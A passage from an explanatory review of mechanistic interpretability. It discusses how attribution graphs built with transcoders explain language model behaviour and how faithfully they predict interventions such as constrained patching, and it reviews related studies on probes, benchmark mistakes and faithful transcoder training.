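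Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they drew one graph for the concept and one for the next token, and then removed features that appeared in only one of the graphs or in both. These are the results for two of the concepts in Gemma:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
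|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The results for toxicity are good evidence that the two graphs identify features with different effects. Palit and colleagues go further and conclude that a model's internal beliefs and its output are separate computations. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because features that appear in only one graph have, almost by definition, little influence on the other target. The shared features are a better test. Removing them reduced both concept scores considerably and often changed the next token, especially for truthfulness. In Llama, removing the features found only in the truthfulness graph did not change the score at all.

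The graphs also helped check what the probes had learned. One feature in the reasoning graphs appeared on 71 prompts that required reasoning and on none that required only recall. It responds to questions that offer two alternatives, such as "formal or casual", so the probe may partly detect how a question is phrased. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, which suggests that it recognises the type of text rather than its sentiment.

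This method could help with long answers and delayed refusals, since a researcher could ask why a model did or didn't recognise a harmful request at a particular word. But someone first has to choose the concept and collect labelled examples to train the probe. A graph of a low score would still contain only active features. Palit and colleagues add that their graphs also omit anything the transcoder missed or mixed up.

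### Tracing mistakes on standard tests

Tan and colleagues changed the target in another way, which partly answers the question of why a model did not do something. They traced the difference between the scores of two tokens:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

Computation that supports both tokens equally cancels out, leaving the reason the model preferred the wrong one. The researchers accepted a token as "right" only if replacing the wrong one with it made the answer correct. They found no such token for about two thirds of the wrong answers on the instruction-following and agent tests, and for more than a third in mathematics and coding. Changing one token did not fix these answers, either because the mistake was spread over many tokens or because the models were too weak to recover.

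The judges who reviewed the usable cases sorted a mistake by type only if they considered it explained, so the size of these samples roughly indicates how often the method worked.

| Test | Usable share of wrong answers | Usable cases that the judges treated as explained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| Coding | 19.6% | 24 of 34 |
| Mathematics | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| Acting as an agent | 17.0% | Most |

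If these small samples are representative, the method explained about 18% of all wrong answers in instruction following, 14% in coding and 13% in mathematics. Mathematics had more usable cases but fewer explanations, so the difference between it and the other tests almost disappears.

The most common explanation for a mistake was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma. In a larger model, the word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing one, but in the smallest model it did not. The judges could identify a missing effect like this only because they knew which word should have mattered. Other mistakes, particularly in coding and on the agent test, came from giving too much weight to irrelevant words.

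Input words alone did not explain 23 of the 57 cases that the researchers examined in more detail, but the graph helped explain some of them. In one case, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly but then continued with "First", the next word of the instructions. In the graph, support for an opening bracket more than doubled at layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but later layers reversed this. The graph shows where the model went wrong but not what information caused the error, because each node stands for everything the model represents at that point.

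These coarse nodes caused the most trouble in mathematics. In one unexplained case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415, and after "1.4" it wrote 0 instead of 1. Explaining this error would probably require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work. For mistakes that build up gradually, they suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

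## How well graphs predict interventions on the original model

A graph could have no error nodes and only clearly labelled features, and still describe steps the original model doesn't take. The transcoder learns to match the outputs of the MLP layers, and different computations can produce the same output. Suppose part of an MLP layer doubles an input, $y = 2x_1$, and a second input, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ throughout the training text. A transcoder that learned $\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2$ would have no reconstruction error on that text. The attribution graph would show two equally strong arrows, one of them from an input the original model doesn't use.

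The replacement and completeness scores would be perfect in this example, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. Researchers could find it by setting $x_2$ to zero, which halves the transcoder's output and leaves the original's unchanged. They have to do this in the original model, because the replacement model would confirm the false arrow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the features come from the transcoder but the effects come from the original model. A misleading transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

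Ameisen and colleagues hoped to reduce the risk by training the transcoder on a broad range of text and making it match every layer's output, not just the model's final prediction. They don't consider this a guarantee, so they also tested the result.

### Changing a feature in the original model

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Adding the change at every layer while the model runs could count it twice, because the original model's layer 3 may respond to what layer 2 has just written. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

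1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature $s$, a range of layers, and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses its sign.
3. Calculate a new MLP output for each layer $\ell$ in the range: $y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\ell}$. Here $a_s$ is the recorded activation, and $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the feature writes to that layer per unit of activation.
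4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the later layers compute normally, with the attention patterns still frozen.

Some of the results follow from the procedure. Suppose the graph has an arrow of weight 2 from feature A to feature B, and the range of fixed layers extends up to B. The layers in between can't respond to a change in A, so multiplying A's activation by $M$ must change B's input by $(M-1) \times 2$. With a factor of −1, B's input falls by 4, whatever the original model would have done in those layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with frozen attention are almost guaranteed to confirm direct effects, and certain to do so when the range ends at B's layer.

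If the graph also has arrows from B to C and from C to the output, suppressing A should weaken C and lower the probability of the token. These indirect effects are the informative part of the test because they depend on how the original model's later layers respond, so they can fail to appear. In the NDAG acronym example, suppressing "Digital" weakened the features for an initial D, but this is weaker evidence than the effect on the final answer.

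A range that is too short leaves out what the feature writes to later layers, and one that is too long fixes the layers whose response the researchers want to observe. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so the researchers expected these features' effect on the answer to level off before the range reached layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the last layer.

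Another version, called iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so that they can respond. It includes more of the indirect effects, but only as the transcoder represents them, and errors build up with each recalculation. This makes it less suitable for checking a graph.

### Does influence predict the effect of removing a feature?

In the first of three systematic tests on 18L, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts. They measured the resulting change in the model's output probabilities as a KL divergence and compared it with three possible predictors: the feature's influence on the output, its direct arrow to the output, and its activation. Influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted the effect best, followed by the direct arrow. They published the correlations as a chart without exact values.

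This supports pruning nodes by influence. It doesn't show that the paths in the graph are correct, because a feature could matter as much as its score predicts but for a different reason than the graph shows.

The second test covered pairs of features. The researchers removed each feature, holding MLP outputs fixed from its own layer to two layers later, and recorded the relative change in the activation of later features. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. In the three published scatter plots, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

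A correlation of 0.72 is good, but rank correlation is a fairly lenient test. If every effect were three times as large as the graph implied, the rankings would still agree perfectly. The researchers also ignored the sign of each effect, because influence has no sign, so a feature that suppressed another would not be counted as an error even if the graph showed it activating that feature.

The range of fixed layers could have raised or lowered the correlation. For target features inside the range or immediately after it, the experiment could measure only direct effects, which were almost certain to agree with the graph, so including these targets probably raised the correlation. But a feature may write to layers beyond the range, and leaving out those effects could have lowered the correlation. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of range arbitrary and don't report separate correlations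 for near and distant targets.

Twenty prompts are also a small sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats causal effects measured inside models as estimates and studies how they vary when researchers resample the data, paraphrase the prompts, or change the comparison input. The correlation of 0.72 would be easier to interpret with a similar analysis, or at least with a measure of how much it varies across the 20 prompts.

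### Disturbing the model and its copy in the same way

The third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models at one token position and observed how it spread through the later layers. They either altered an earlier feature, added a random direction, or added the direction to which a feature's encoder responds. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic, because a random direction may hardly affect the model and an encoder direction affects the transcoder as strongly as possible.

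At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed state from the disturbed one. This gave a change $\Delta$ for the original and a change $\hat{\Delta}$ for the copy, which they compared in two ways:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{\Delta}}{\lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert \hat{\Delta} \rVert} \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

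Cosine similarity is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, even if their sizes differ. The normalised error also depends on their sizes, and it would be 1 for a copy that didn't respond at all.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. If the copy's change had exactly the right size, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the copy may get the size roughly right at this point, with most of the error in the direction. The error is still substantial, since the typical difference between the two changes is about 63% as large as the true change.

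The two models then diverged from layer to layer. The error in direction grew gradually, but the error in size could become what the researchers call "catastrophic". They suspect that the frozen normalisation caused this. When a disturbance makes the numbers in the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the effect on later layers. The copy still divides by the number recorded on the undisturbed prompt.

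Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. But reconstruction error, agreement with the original model's next token, and the replacement score all improved as dictionaries grew. Choosing a transcoder by those measures could therefore mean picking one whose graphs predict interventions less well.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalised error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster. At least in this test, the shorter graphs from cross-layer transcoders were not much less faithful to the original model, even though merging steps that the model takes one after another might have made them less accurate.

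The third test gives less favourable results than the second partly because it is harder. It compares the models' whole internal state and lets the disturbance spread freely, including to features that were inactive on the prompt. But the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test leaves out one source of disagreement. In normal use, a disturbance would also change which tokens the original model attends to.

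Ameisen and colleagues conclude that they can predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long path from an early feature to the answer, though the long paths are usually what make a graph interesting.

### Why features need such a strong push

Researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the model's answer changed, although setting a feature to zero should remove its contribution if the graph is complete. When they added a feature from another prompt, they often had to activate it far more strongly than normal. For example, they used a sixfold activation to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites.

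Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but the experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Changing a feature over a limited range of layers leaves out some of what it writes. A supernode may also contain only some of the features that do the same job, and the error nodes may contain others that the transcoder never learned.

A simple calculation shows how this leads to negative factors. Suppose that the selected features carry a fraction $f$ of a concept's total effect on the answer, and that the effect is proportional to their activation. To cancel the whole effect, researchers need to multiply the activations by

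$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

The factor is −1 if the features carry half of the effect and −5 if they carry a sixth. Setting the features to zero would remove only their own share, which might be too little to change the answer.

The acronym case fits this account. Reversing the sign of the group that promotes an A in the right position barely changed the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. That group contains only one feature, compared with six in the equivalent group for D. The A feature also affects the answer mainly indirectly, through the features for "DA".

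However, a strong push could also change the answer by disrupting the model in ways unrelated to the proposed mechanism, so the required strength does not measure $f$. Comparing the effect with that of other features pushed equally hard helps to separate the two explanations. Hanna and Ameisen, and Birardi and Paulo, ran controls with random features in open models, and these features rarely or never produced the intended answer. Their results suggest that the labelled features have a specific effect, but not that the model relies on them as heavily as the graph implies.

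### Weak fidelity and successful case studies

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay in the third test seems to conflict with their many successful experiments on individual prompts, but they point out that those experiments were "very coarse". The team usually changed several features at once and checked only whether other groups of features, or the answer, moved in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

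Both results can be true because changing a group of features averages out errors in the individual arrows. If the graph's error for each feature were as large as the feature's true effect, and the errors were independent, the relative error for a group of nine would be only a third as large. Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than predicting its size, which is what the copy does worst.

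Given this explanation, the case studies support claims such as "the Texas features promote Austin", but not claims about the strength of individual arrows or the exact layers involved. Ameisen and colleagues write that researchers would ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but none of the case studies comes close to testing that.

Choosing the layers with the largest effect is a more serious problem because it gives a false hypothesis several chances to pass. If each of 17 possible ranges had an independent 5% chance of producing a misleading effect, at least one would do so 58% of the time. The real risk is smaller because neighbouring ranges give similar results. In the acronym case, the researchers chose the range by its effect on the answer, not on the other groups. The pattern across those groups, such as the weaker "DA" features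 after suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics", is therefore better evidence than the size of the change in the answer.

Grouping features may also hide errors. A May 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that features that activate on very similar passages and promote very similar tokens can have different causal effects on the model. In its example, a question about the colour of grass activates several features for the word "green" and for related contexts. A researcher would naturally put these features in one supernode. An intervention on the whole group could then succeed even if some of the features had little effect or a different one.

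Running the same coarse test on randomly chosen paths, in graphs not selected for readability, would show how often a path passes just because the test is easy.

### Tests on other models

The closest known equivalent of Anthropic's second test on an open model is in *DifFRACT*, which studied the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The researchers removed one feature at a time in the original model, measured the change in the input to every other feature in the graph, and compared these changes with the influence the graph implied. They describe the fidelity as comparable to Anthropic's, although the two tests are not identical. The 86 graph targets came from their own case studies, so they are not an independent sample, but the researchers did not hand-pick the pairs of features within each graph. The result is encouraging for per-layer transcoders, but image generators work differently from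 language models.

Most published interventions on open language models resemble the case studies. Researchers change a labelled group of features and check the model's answer, which tests whether the label is useful but not whether the graph's arrows have the right strength. The full set of tests should be feasible, since Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe open software, *circuit-tracer*, for finding and verifying such graphs.

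Researchers can also test a graph by comparing it with a mechanism found by other means. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for GPT-2 on the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. An earlier study had worked out the mechanism without transcoders. Goodfire concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but sees hints that they break the mechanism down differently from the model. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which information the model uses, but it matters more for predicting how the model will behave when part of the mechanism changes.

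*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in the model itself with MEMIT, a method that alters the weights of MLP layers, and drew graphs before and after the edit with the same transcoder. Over 20 trials, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, and completeness by about 0.06. Neither changed noticeably on prompts about related facts. The scores fell because the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer reproduce. This is partly reassuring, since the mismatch lowered the scores instead of producing a wrong graph that looked complete. However, the edit changed the MLP outputs, and a transcoder's error measures mismatches in those outputs directly. The error would not reveal a transcoder that computes the right outputs in the wrong way.

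### Training transcoders to be faithful

Researchers could also train transcoders to be faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal called Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original layer. A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, so the penalty pushes the transcoder to respond to small interventions as the original layer does. In the example with two identical inputs, the original's derivatives are 2 and 0 and the transcoder's are 1 and 1, so the penalty would expose the mistake even though the outputs always agree. It would not guarantee accuracy for large changes, such as those made with the strong negative factors in the case studies.

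A different proposal is to train for the replacement model's overall behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, transcoders had reconstruction errors in the same range as sparse versions of the model's own neurons, but replacing the MLP layers with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more. The researchers had trained the neuron versions partly to match the original's predictions, which may explain some of the gap. They argue that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own, and that changing it should have the same effect as changing the original.

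*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a related check that compares three ways of replacing a model's MLP layers: one at a time, all at once with each given the correct input, and all at once with errors allowed to spread. A perfectly faithful replacement would do about equally well in all three cases. The paper's method, VPD, breaks down a model's parameters instead of imitating its activations, and it achieved a better trade-off between performance and sparsity than either kind of transcoder. The researchers note that some of this advantage may come from training VPD on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders learned to match each layer separately, so they also retrained the transcoders on the final predictions.
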